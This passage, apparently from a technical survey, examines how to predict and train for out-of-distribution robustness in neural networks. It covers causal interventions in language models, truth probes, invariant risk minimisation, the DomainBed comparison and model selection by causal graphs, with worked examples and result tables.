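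A more direct test would be to train many varied networks on Waterbirds and compute two paired-change scores for each, one for the background and one for the bird. We could then check whether these scores predict accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background among networks with similar in-distribution accuracy. The scores should be computed on the networks' outputs as well as on $h$, because retraining the last layer can raise accuracy on that combination without changing $h$.

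## Checking the idea inside language models

Editing an image to change the background behind a bird may leave traces of the edit. In a language model, a network that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, researchers can instead change the hidden representation directly. They copy part of the representation of one text into that of another and check whether the model's answer changes as it should. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used such swaps to predict which answers a model would get right after a shift in its inputs. This is the closest test in language models of the strong version of the claim.

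### Finding a variable in the activations

The method starts from an algorithm that a person could write down. One task is to decide whether an item's price, given in the prompt, lies between two other prices. The algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, and returns yes if both are true. The result of each check is a variable with two possible values. The rest of the prompt, such as the currency sign and the wording, is background.

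Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds where the network stores each variable by using pairs of inputs, a base and a source. Suppose the base item's price is below both bounds, so the correct answer is no, while the source item's price is above its own lower bound. Replacing the base's lower-bound result with the source's would change the algorithm's output to yes. DAS searches for the part of $h$ that changes the network's output in the same way when copied from the source to the base.

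A variable rarely sits in a single activation, so DAS searches over directions in $h$. If the rows of a matrix $Q$ are the chosen directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the swap produces

$$h_{\text{new}} = (I - Q^\top Q)\,h_{\text{base}} + Q^\top Q\,h_{\text{source}}.$$

The first term keeps the base's content outside those directions, and the second adds the source's content along them. For example, with two activations and the single direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, a base of $(1, 3)$ and a source of $(5, 1)$ give $(2, 4)$. The sum of the activations changes from 4 to 6, the source's sum, while their difference stays the same.

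The network computes its answer from $h_{\text{new}}$. Training adjusts $Q$, but not the network, to make the algorithm's predicted answer more likely. Huang and colleagues used 10,000 pairs of inputs that the network had answered correctly. They located the lower-bound check around layers 8 to 10 and the upper-bound check around layers 11 and 12, at the whole-number part of the item's price.

The pairs must also separate the variable from anything that always accompanies it. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training texts mention no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose a masculine word could represent either the profession or the gender, and swaps among such texts could not show which one it represents.

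### Testing one answer against many backgrounds

Counterfactual simulation uses the located variables to assess a new answer. Suppose the prompts now use an unfamiliar currency sign, and the network wrongly answers yes when asked whether 9.10 lies between 3.50 and 8.25. If it had followed the algorithm, it would have answered yes only if both checks came out true.

To test the upper-bound check, take an input that the network answered correctly in the familiar format, such as a price of 7 and a range from 2 to 5. This price passes the lower-bound check but fails the upper one, so the answer was no. Now insert the upper-bound activations from the new input. If they really encode "true", the answer should become yes. The method repeats the swap with $k$ familiar inputs, uses the algorithm to work out the expected answer for each, and computes

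$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[\text{answer after swap } i = \text{expected answer}].$$

The score is the fraction of swaps that give the expected answer, so 18 out of 20 gives 0.9. If the score is only 0.3, the network's original yes probably came from something other than the two checks. Some familiar inputs are uninformative. For example, the network seems to answer no as soon as the lower-bound check fails, so swapping the upper-bound check into such an input doesn't change the answer.

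This score measures robustness by keeping one variable fixed, varying the rest of $h$ and recording how steady the answer is. It resembles a paired-change score for the answer, except that the edit happens inside the network. The network can therefore keep any amount of background information in $h$ without a penalty, as long as that information doesn't affect the answer.

A high score does not guarantee a correct answer. If the network had wrongly encoded 9.10 as 7.10, the upper-bound check would have come out true, and inserting its result elsewhere would reliably produce a yes. The method can detect an answer that bypassed the usual mechanism, but not one that the mechanism produced from a wrong value.

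### Results on ten shifts

Huang and colleagues mainly tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Besides judging price ranges, the model had to name the person who receives a gift in a short story, give the country of a city, answer multiple-choice exam questions, and follow an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. Each task had two shifts that changed the prompt but not the correct way to solve the task.

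The researchers compared counterfactual simulation with output confidence, which is based on the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of its answer, and with probes trained to predict correctness from $h$. They scored each method by AUROC, with correct answers as the positive cases, so guessing would score 0.5. Counterfactual simulation was best on eight of the ten shifts, and its average AUROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. The table shows six of the shifts, with the best version of output confidence for each:

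| Shift | Model's accuracy, before and after | Output confidence | Probe on the prompt's last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift story with Chinese names | 98%, 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Prices with a new currency sign | 96%, 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Cities, prompt in another language | 90%, 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Exam with a misleading extra option | 65%, 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
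| Harry Potter, question reworded | 97%, 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |
| Harry Potter, longer passages | 97%, 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

On familiar inputs, counterfactual simulation was the best method on only two of the five tasks. On the price-range task, it scored 0.907 and the probe scored 0.955. After the currency changed, the probe lost most of its predictive power, while counterfactual simulation lost little. A researcher who chose between them using familiar data would have picked the probe, which did worse after the change.

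In another experiment, Huang and colleagues varied the size of the shift by changing which country the two worked examples in the city task's prompts came from. With both examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy was 89%, and output confidence and counterfactual simulation both scored about 0.93. With both from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and output confidence scored 0.74, but counterfactual simulation still scored 0.93.

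These results support the idea that a signal the network uses to solve a task predicts correctness better after a shift than one that only accompanies correct answers. But locating that signal in $h$ isn't enough. When the currency changed, the score of a probe that read the activations of the causal variables fell from 0.955 to 0.693, so the swaps seem to contribute much of the benefit. Some representations in earlier layers also strongly affected the answer but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the network computes these easily whether or not its final answer is right.

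### What the method needs

Counterfactual simulation requires an algorithm for the task, which someone has to propose and check. This is easy for price ranges and hard for an exam that covers both algebra and international law. For the exam, Huang and colleagues used only the fact that every question requires the model to pick one of several options. The method scored 0.785 on the ordinary exam questions, while output confidence scored 0.810.

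It can also require a rule for reading the answer from the model's text. On the currency shift, the score of 0.856 depends on such a rule. Comparing the first tokens of the output instead gave 0.624, no better than confidence.

The method also takes a lot of compute, because the model has to generate a new answer for every swap. If an answer takes 98 tokens, the length Huang and colleagues used for price ranges, 20 swaps take 1,960 passes through the model. For this reason, they did not run the method on a 70-billion-parameter model.

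The experiments also assume part of what the causal argument requires, namely that the relationship between the stable signal and the label stays the same. That relationship cannot change here, because a price of 5.10 lies between 3.50 and 8.25 in any currency, whereas the relationship between rainfall and the harvest changed when farmers irrigated their fields.

Finally, the method predicts which of one network's answers are correct, not which of two networks will generalise better. Averaging the scores over many new inputs might rank networks, but Huang and colleagues did not try this. Such an average could also give a good score to a network that consistently computes wrong values.

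### Compression and late generalisation

Conklin and Smith (2024), in *Representations as Language*, compared small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained the networks to turn questions about films into database queries, then tested them on questions that followed the same grammar but put familiar words into new contexts. A second task was to turn sentences into logical expressions.

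They measured how much of the available space the representations occupied. For each activation, they divided the range between its lowest and highest value into $N$ bins of equal width and found the share $p_{dn}$ of the token vectors whose activation $d$ fell in bin $n$. The entropy, averaged over all $D$ activations, is

$$H = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\sum_{n=1}^{N} -p_{dn}\log p_{dn}.$$

The rescaled score is 1 when the values are spread evenly across the bins and 0 when they are all in the same bin. With four bins, shares of 25% each give a score of 1, while shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 0.68. A falling score means the representations are becoming compressed.

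The medium-sized network reached its highest accuracy on the training and validation questions by about step 1,000. It began to succeed on the OOD questions only about 10,000 steps later, and its representations slowly compressed in between. Conklin and Smith interpret the compression as growing robustness to noise. Once a network fits its training data, further updates to its weights are mostly random, so its representations need to withstand small disturbances. They compare compression to Morse code, because telling a dot from a dash on a noisy line is easier than telling 26 letters apart.

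This interpretation is plausible, but Conklin and Smith did not test it by adding noise to the networks. Random updates also disturb the weights, and Braun and colleagues showed that in linear networks, robustness to noise in the weights can differ greatly from robustness to noise in the inputs. The entropy measure can also mislead. A single extreme value widens all the bins for that activation and puts the other values into fewer bins, so the score can fall even when most of the representations haven't moved.

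As with Hazratian and Zia's checkpoints, the timing is weak evidence of a causal link. The changes were also modest. At the end of training, the medium-sized network still had an entropy score of 0.95, and its OOD accuracy was only 7.6% on the film questions and 27.8% on the second task.

Comparing ten runs of the same network that differed only in their random starting points avoids the problem of timing. Across these runs, OOD accuracy had a correlation of 0.65 ($p = 0.04$) with how separately the network represented different pairs of neighbouring words, which is a measure of organisation, not of compression or robustness. With only ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is wide, from about 0.03 to 0.91. The study also had ten such measures, and if they were independent and unrelated to accuracy, at least one would reach $p < 0.05$ about 40% of the time.

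*Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025) extended the analysis to larger language models with a new way of estimating entropy. Representations became compressed late in training in Pythia, which predicts the next token, but not in BERT, which fills in missing words. Late compression therefore does not occur in all language models.

Conklin also took 25 versions of BERT with different random starting points and measured their representations before further training on specific tasks. Overall entropy did not predict their later scores on either of the two tasks Conklin focused on. One task tests how the meanings of two sentences relate, and scores on it had a correlation of 0.41 with the share of the representation devoted to neighbouring words. The other is to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative, and scores on it had a correlation of 0.25 with the share devoted to single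 words.

Conklin gives $p < 0.001$ for the first correlation, but the calculation treats five fine-tuned copies of each BERT as independent. With 25 independent models, a correlation of 0.41 would only just be distinguishable from chance. These results, like the work on class geometry in image classifiers, suggest that the most useful kind of representation depends on the task.

### Signals of truth under rewording

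In a different line of work, a probe trained on $h$ can often distinguish true statements from false ones. If the probe detects truth itself, it should keep working when the wording or topic changes.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a linear probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of this kind. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", was close to 0, meaning that they ranked nearly every false statement above every true one.

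A probe that detects only whether a city and a country belong together would behave this way, because that match predicts truth perfectly in statements without the word "not". In the middle layers, the same training produced probes that also worked on negated statements, so the conclusion could depend on which layer was tested.

Harder tasks caused probe failures that switching layers did not fix. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country scored 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the information was present in $h$ but in a different direction. The direction separating true from false simple statements also became almost perpendicular to the original one when Poulis and colleagues asked the model whether a statement was correct instead of only presenting it.

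These failures could come from the probe or from the representation. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, separated these causes by training new probes on the altered text. If a new probe also fails, the signal has weakened, at least in the activations the probe reads. They tested ten models on statements with typos, extra punctuation, unusual word order or negation, and on French and Spanish translations.

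New probes were accurate on negated statements, so the earlier failures on those statements seem to come from the probes. But even the new probes became less accurate as typos, punctuation and unusual word order made the text less like ordinary writing. Translation also reduced their accuracy substantially, although the models did not assign the translated text lower probability. Accuracy fell just as steeply on exam questions that the model normally answered correctly, so a correct answer to the original question does not indicate a robust representation.

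Haller and colleagues measured this decline with a slope, where 0 means the separation of true and false statements doesn't weaken as text becomes more unusual. One of the smaller models, Gemma-3 4B, had a slope of −0.07, while the largest, Llama 3.1 70B, had −1.53. But when the researchers asked the Llama models directly whether statements were true, the larger ones were slightly more robust, so the hidden representations and the outputs again rank the models differently. One possible reason is that the probes read only the last token of each statement, and a larger model may keep the relevant information elsewhere. Machine translation and heavy typos can also damage a statement's meaning, so some of the decline may be appropriate.

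*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the successes and failures. It describes probes for five types of truth, including empirical, logical and ethical. A probe trained on one type often did poorly on another, but a probe trained on all five did well. So there is a general direction for truth as well as more specialised ones, and training on a single type doesn't reliably find it. This resembles the earlier argument for using several environments.

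The similarity between two probes' directions, adjusted for how $h$ varies, explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between types. But computing this similarity requires a trained probe for each type, and therefore labelled statements from the new type, which could be used to test the old probe directly. Intervening on the general direction, which is the most stable across topics, also affected the model's behaviour less than intervening on the specialised ones.

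### What hidden representations add to simpler predictors

A signal of correctness in $h$ should be compared with easier ways of predicting errors, just as robustness scores for image classifiers should be compared with in-distribution accuracy. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measures how much hidden representations improve a predictor that already uses the model's output. On multiple-choice questions, they raised AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a second task, which depended on whether an identifier existed in a database, they raised it by only 0.002 and 0.004. That task left little room for improvement, because for Qwen, the identifier alone was enough to reach an AUROC of 0.98.

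*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares how well hidden representations and features of the prompt, such as the category of the question, predict correctness. The hidden representation was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best prompt-based predictor. Within single categories, it ranged from 3.0 points better to 2.5 points worse. All of these differences are small enough to be noise.

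The paper contrasts correctness with whether a model refuses to answer or makes something up. The model makes that choice, so its activations must encode it. Correctness depends on how the answer relates to the world, which the model doesn't need to represent. This limits what any measurement of $h$ can reveal about correctness. However, the comparison used test questions from the same source as the training questions. Hidden representations could add more after a shift, since output confidence became much less informative on several of the shifts that Huang and colleagues tested.

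## Choosing and training models by these scores

Researchers can use a robustness score to choose among networks trained without it, or they can add it to the training objective. Training is the harder test of a score. A correlation between the score and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy may well hold among networks that were not trained to improve the score. But training on the score adjusts millions of weights in whatever way improves it, including ways unrelated to the property the score is meant to measure. For example, a network can lower a penalty on how far $h$ moves when the background changes by shrinking $h$ and undoing the shrinkage in the next layer, while still relying on the background as much as before.

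### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) doesn't penalise movement in $h$. It aims for an invariant predictor, in which the same final classifier is the best choice in every environment. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, state the full objective as

$$\min_{\phi,\,g}\ \sum_e R_e(g\circ\phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad g\in\arg\min_{g'} R_e(g'\circ\phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

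Enforcing this exactly would mean finding the best final classifier for every environment after each change to $\phi$. The practical version lets $\phi$ output the answer directly, multiplies that answer by a number $w$, and checks whether moving $w$ away from 1 would reduce the error in any environment:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_e \left[R_e(\phi) + \lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R_e(w\cdot\phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right].$$

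The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. For the harvest, with squared error, the derivative is $-2E[\phi(Y-\phi)]$, which gives these penalties before multiplying by $\lambda$:

| Formula | Penalty, local mill | Penalty, national mill | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ (rainfall) | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| $\tfrac12X_1+\tfrac12X_2$ | 0 | 20.25 | 4.25 |
| Always the average | 0 | 0 | 4.00 |
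| $0.45X_1-0.16X_2$ | 0 | 0 | 3.42 |

The last formula has zero penalty even though it uses the mill's intake, because the penalty measures only whether rescaling the whole answer would reduce the error, not whether each input has the right weight. Here the error term rules the formula out, since using rainfall alone gives a lower total error. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor can have zero penalty without being invariant, and they leave open whether the error term always rules out such predictors. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) argues that the practical penalty can miss the invariant solution.

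### The coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on handwritten digits, with one label for 0 to 4 and another for 5 to 9. They flipped a random quarter of the labels, so a network that recognises every digit is right only 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green. The colour matches the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of test images.

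A network that uses colour should be more confident in the environment where colour is more reliable. Its best log-odds are 1.39 where colour is right 80% of the time and 2.20 where it is right 90% of the time, so no single output suits both. For a network that reads shapes, the best log-odds are 1.10 in both. The penalty detects this difference, which is small. A colour network that always outputs log-odds of 1.73, the best compromise, has a log loss of 0.85 summed over both environments, compared with 1.12 for the shape network. Its penalty is only 0.015, so the weight $\lambda$ has to exceed about 19 before the shape network has the lower total of log loss and weighted penalty.

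A very large $\lambda$ also risks producing a network that always gives both labels a 50% chance, because such a network has no penalty. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports what looks like this outcome. On one version of the coloured digits, training with the IRM penalty gave a loss of 0.69 on both training and test images, which is ln 2, the log loss of a constant 50% guess. Ordinary training gave a loss of 0.36 on the training images and 1.44 on the test images. The IRM network was stable across environments, apparently because it had learned nothing from the images and made the same guess for all of them.

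### Too few environments

Even the full condition can allow a predictor that relies on unstable signals. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies data in which each environment has its own relationship between the label and a set of unstable features. Suppose these features are brightness and blur, each with a variance of 1. For images with the label $+1$, they average 3 and 1 in one environment and 1 and 3 in another, and the signs reverse for the label $-1$. Each feature's relationship to the label changes, but their sum averages 4 in both environments. The best classifier based on the sum is therefore the same in both, so it satisfies IRM's condition, and using the sum along with the stable signal reduces the training error. A third environment, with averages of 2 and −1, would expose the problem because the sum would average only 1.

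Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that, for linear data, IRM reliably finds the right predictor only if there are more training environments than unstable features. Photographs have many unstable features, and few projects have data from that many environments, such as different hospitals or cameras.

The result for non-linear networks is more worrying. One can construct a network that ignores the unstable features near the values seen in training and uses them everywhere else. With 1,000 unstable features, and "near" set to a fairly narrow range, this network differs from the ideal one on fewer than 3 in every 100 trillion training inputs, so its penalty is also tiny. In an environment far enough from the training data, it behaves as if it had received ordinary training, and if the unstable features reverse, it is almost always wrong.

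This proves that such networks exist, but not that training produces them. However, a paired-change score that draws its new values from the training data would also miss the fault, because $h$ barely changes within their range. The test should therefore include values of the signal that did not occur in training.

### The DomainBed comparison

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ordinary training with IRM and seven other methods. Their software, DomainBed, trained 45,900 networks on seven image data sets, hiding one environment at a time for testing. Every method has settings to choose, such as $\lambda$, and they tried three ways of choosing them. The table gives average OOD accuracy:

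| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM | Best alternative | Ordinary, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment left out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Labelled images from the test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

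No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. On the coloured digits, IRM had a large advantage only when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose its settings using labelled test images, which would not normally be available. Models that rely on colour score well on held-out images from the training environments, so choosing settings by those scores produces an IRM model that also relies on colour. They conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

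The comparison weakens the claim that IRM is useful in general more than it weakens the causal argument. In the data sets other than the coloured digits, a new environment changes how the images look but probably not how an image relates to its label. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* that IRM and ordinary training reach the same solution under such shifts, with similar amounts of data. When a shortcut comes from a hidden common cause or is an effect of the label, ordinary training remains biased even with unlimited data, while IRM can come close to the right predictor if there are enough environments. In their experiments, IRM did much better on three versions of the coloured digits with such shortcuts, and neither method was clearly better on a fourth without them.

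Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) offer a further explanation in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*. With few training environments, nobody can verify the conditions that would guarantee generalisation, and a penalty that encourages those conditions may also remove stable information from $h$. They point out that combining several networks, or averaging the weights from several points in a training run, has beaten ordinary training by a wide margin. Neither approach targets invariance directly.

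### Adding compression

IRM can also fail when the stable signal determines the label completely. Suppose the stable signal $s$ and a shortcut $u$ are each $+1$ or $-1$. The label always equals $s$, and $u$ matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in another. The formula $s + 0.5u$ has the right sign for every training input, so no classifier can be more accurate in either environment. If $u$ then becomes three times as large and always has the opposite sign to $s$, the formula gives $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$ when $s$ is 1, and every prediction is wrong.

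Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, propose requiring invariance and also limiting how much information the representation holds. In the example, $s$ takes 1 bit to record, while $s + 0.5u$ has four possible values and takes about 1.6 bits, so compression removes the shortcut. They prove that a combination of this kind fixes key failures of IRM when the stable signal holds all the information about the label, and preserves IRM's successes when the signal holds only part of it.

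The theorem needs much stronger limits on the shift than the corresponding results for linear regression. Vuong and colleagues explain that one requirement is that the stable signal's values in the new environment also occur in training. Otherwise, OOD generalisation is impossible even in a simple linear classification task. As with Achille and Soatto's bound, compression can't remove a shortcut that matches the label perfectly in training.

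### Shortcuts in text

IRM did much better in one set of experiments on text. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, created shortcuts in three ways. In one, the label determined a word, such as "moon" or "sun", that they inserted throughout the text. In another, a hidden variable affected both the label and an inserted cue. In the third, they kept mostly texts in which a feature such as length happened to match the label. The shortcut was stronger in one training environment than in the other, and misleading in the test environment. Each cell gives OOD accuracy with ordinary training, then with IRM:

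| Source of the shortcut | Helpfulness of book reviews | Topic of news articles | Genre of film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label itself | 11.7%, 67.2% | 41.7%, 79.8% | 14.7%, 72.8% |
| A hidden common cause | 50.1%, 63.8% | 24.4%, 69.9% | 62.2%, 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4%, 72.1% | 75.6%, 83.6% | 20.9%, 70.1% |

IRM improved OOD accuracy in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but lowered accuracy in familiar conditions by 2.2 to 11.7 points. The gains tended to be larger when the shortcut's strength differed more between the two training environments, and IRM cannot detect a shortcut whose strength is the same in both.

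The researchers also tested a shortcut that occurs naturally in biographies, where gender predicts profession. They resampled the texts so that gender matched the usual pattern for the profession 99% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, then reversed the pattern for testing. Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy rose from 43.4% to 78.8%. Accuracy rose for every pair, but it reached only 47.1% for attorneys and paralegals, which is worse than guessing.

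Actors' names were a harder case because a language model already associates them with other things. The researchers added Morgan Freeman's name to positive film reviews and Adam Sandler's to negative ones. With ordinary training, a misleading name lowered accuracy by 18.6 points, and accuracy over all the test reviews was 73.9%. With $\lambda = 100$, the drop shrank to 4.9 points, but overall accuracy fell to 70.4%. With $\lambda = 10$, the drop was 14.6 points and overall accuracy was 74.5%.

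These results concern only the final layer, because Grunenwald and colleagues kept the language model, DistilBERT, fixed and trained a linear layer on its output. $h$ was therefore identical under both methods. Like the results on last-layer retraining, theirs show that a network can stop using a shortcut that remains in $h$. IRM has the advantage of needing labels only for the environment each text came from, not for the shortcut.

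The researchers also chose $\lambda$ by OOD accuracy, as in the most favourable DomainBed comparison. Ordinary training still had higher OOD accuracy than IRM with the best $\lambda$ in all 12 tests with a hidden common cause, by 0.9 to 3.3 points. The gains in the middle row of the table are therefore less secure than the others.

### Choosing by conditional independence

If validation accuracy leads people to choose networks that use shortcuts, a different selection rule might help more than a different penalty. Salaudeen and Koyejo trained networks with two representations, one meant to be stable and the other specific to each environment. Under their causal graph, the two representations should be independent among inputs with the same label and environment. They measured the dependence between them on held-out data from the training environments and selected the network where it was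 lowest.

Besides the coloured digits, they tested two sets of pictures in which the style or source of a picture predicted its label, but in opposite ways in two environments. All three tasks had two possible labels. The table shows the better of their two versions for each task:

| Task | Worst environment, ordinary training | Worst environment, best alternative | Worst environment, their method | Average, ordinary training | Average, their method |
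|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 10.0% | 10.2% | 53.0% | 51.5% | 55.9% |
| Urban or non-urban subjects | 31.2% | 37.7% | 62.3% | 57.2% | 63.4% |
| Animate or inanimate subjects | 37.9% | 41.3% | 49.6% | 55.9% | 51.9% |

The gains in the worst environment are large, but two of the three results are close to chance. On ordinary photographs of urban and non-urban subjects, the network scored 65.0%, while one trained in the ordinary way scored 97.6%. A representation that holds almost no information is nearly independent of everything, so choosing the lowest dependence can favour networks that have learned very little. Requiring a minimum accuracy in familiar conditions would guard against this.

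Salaudeen and Koyejo selected only their own networks this way and chose the alternatives by validation accuracy, so these figures don't separate the effect of selection from that of training. Another of their results suggests that selection matters a lot. When they chose IRM's settings using labelled data from the environment where colour reverses, its accuracy there rose from 10.0% to 51.0%, close to their own method's.

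### Choosing by a causal graph

In *Improving Model Robustness Using Causal Knowledge*, Kyono and van der Schaar (2019) separated selection from training more cleanly by training 100 identical networks before scoring any of them. For each network, they replaced the target's true values with the network's predictions and measured how well the resulting data fitted a known causal graph. Each network's score was this measure plus its prediction error.

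They removed the arrows leading out of the target because anything downstream of it might change. For the harvest, that leaves only the arrow from rainfall. Once we know the rainfall, the rainfall formula's prediction has no variance, while the two-input formula's prediction still has a variance of 0.5 from the mill. The rainfall formula therefore fits the graph better, although it has the larger error on the training data. A constant prediction would also fit the graph, which is why the score needs the error term.

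On simulated data with 4 to 64 variables, Kyono and van der Schaar changed the noise in at least one variable and compared the top 10% of networks by their score with the top 10% by validation error. The networks ranked highest by their score had lower error on the changed data. The score also worked better on four public data sets, where they held out the highest or lowest fifth of one variable's values. It did so again on records of 46,817 heart-failure patients, where they trained on one clinical study and tested on the others. They plot the gains but don't state their size. An incomplete causal graph still helped, but a wrong one made the choice of networks worse, especially when it was further from the truth.

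The simulations are designed to satisfy the method's assumptions, including that there are no hidden common causes. On the public data, the researchers ran an algorithm on the entire data set to find missing arrows, so the held-out cases influenced the graph. The score also requires named variables and uses only the network's answers, so it can't be applied directly to the hidden representation of a photograph.

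### From scores to a decision

A researcher who fixes the environments, signals, layer, distance measure and edits in advance can use the scores and in-distribution accuracy to make one of three decisions.

One network is preferable to another if its answers change less when the unstable signal changes and at least as much when the stable signal changes. The difference between the networks on the unstable signal should be clearly larger than their difference on a control edit, such as replacing one lake with another, and should persist for values of the signal outside the training range. If the network was trained to improve this score, the evidence should come from a signal or type of edit that the training didn't use.

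The steadier network may be less accurate in familiar conditions, and labelled images with edited backgrounds help to decide whether the trade is worthwhile. Suppose network A is right on 91% of ordinary images and 88% of those with a misleading background, while network B is right on 94% and 70%. If a share $q$ of future images has misleading backgrounds, A is more accurate when

$$91 - 3q > 94 - 24q,$$

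which means when $q$ exceeds one seventh, or about 14%.

**Data from a new environment are needed** if nobody can say whether $q$ is likely to be above or below that threshold, if the causal graph is in doubt, or if the ranking changes with the layer or the edit. They are also needed if all the training environments share something that might change, such as a brand of scanner. If the unstable signal strongly affects $h$ but not the answer, the current network may be safe to use, though anyone who retrains its final layer should test it again.

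The new sample can often be small. Inputs on which both networks give the same answer don't affect the difference in accuracy, so only the disagreements need labels. Suppose networks A and B choose between two possible answers and disagree on 30% of inputs, and A is right on two thirds of those. A is then 10 percentage points more accurate. With 116 inputs, about 35 of which need labels, that difference is two standard errors. At the same rate of disagreement, a difference of 2 points would take about 3,000 inputs and 900 labels to reach two standard errors.

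The score should be dropped if it does not help to rank networks with similar in-distribution accuracy in environments that already have labels, or if a network that has learned almost nothing gets one of the best scores. It should also be dropped if training improves the score but not accuracy in environments where the shortcut fails, or if the new task has different labels. Where enough labelled data from the intended environment are available, networks should be chosen by their accuracy on those data, even if that favours the less steady one.
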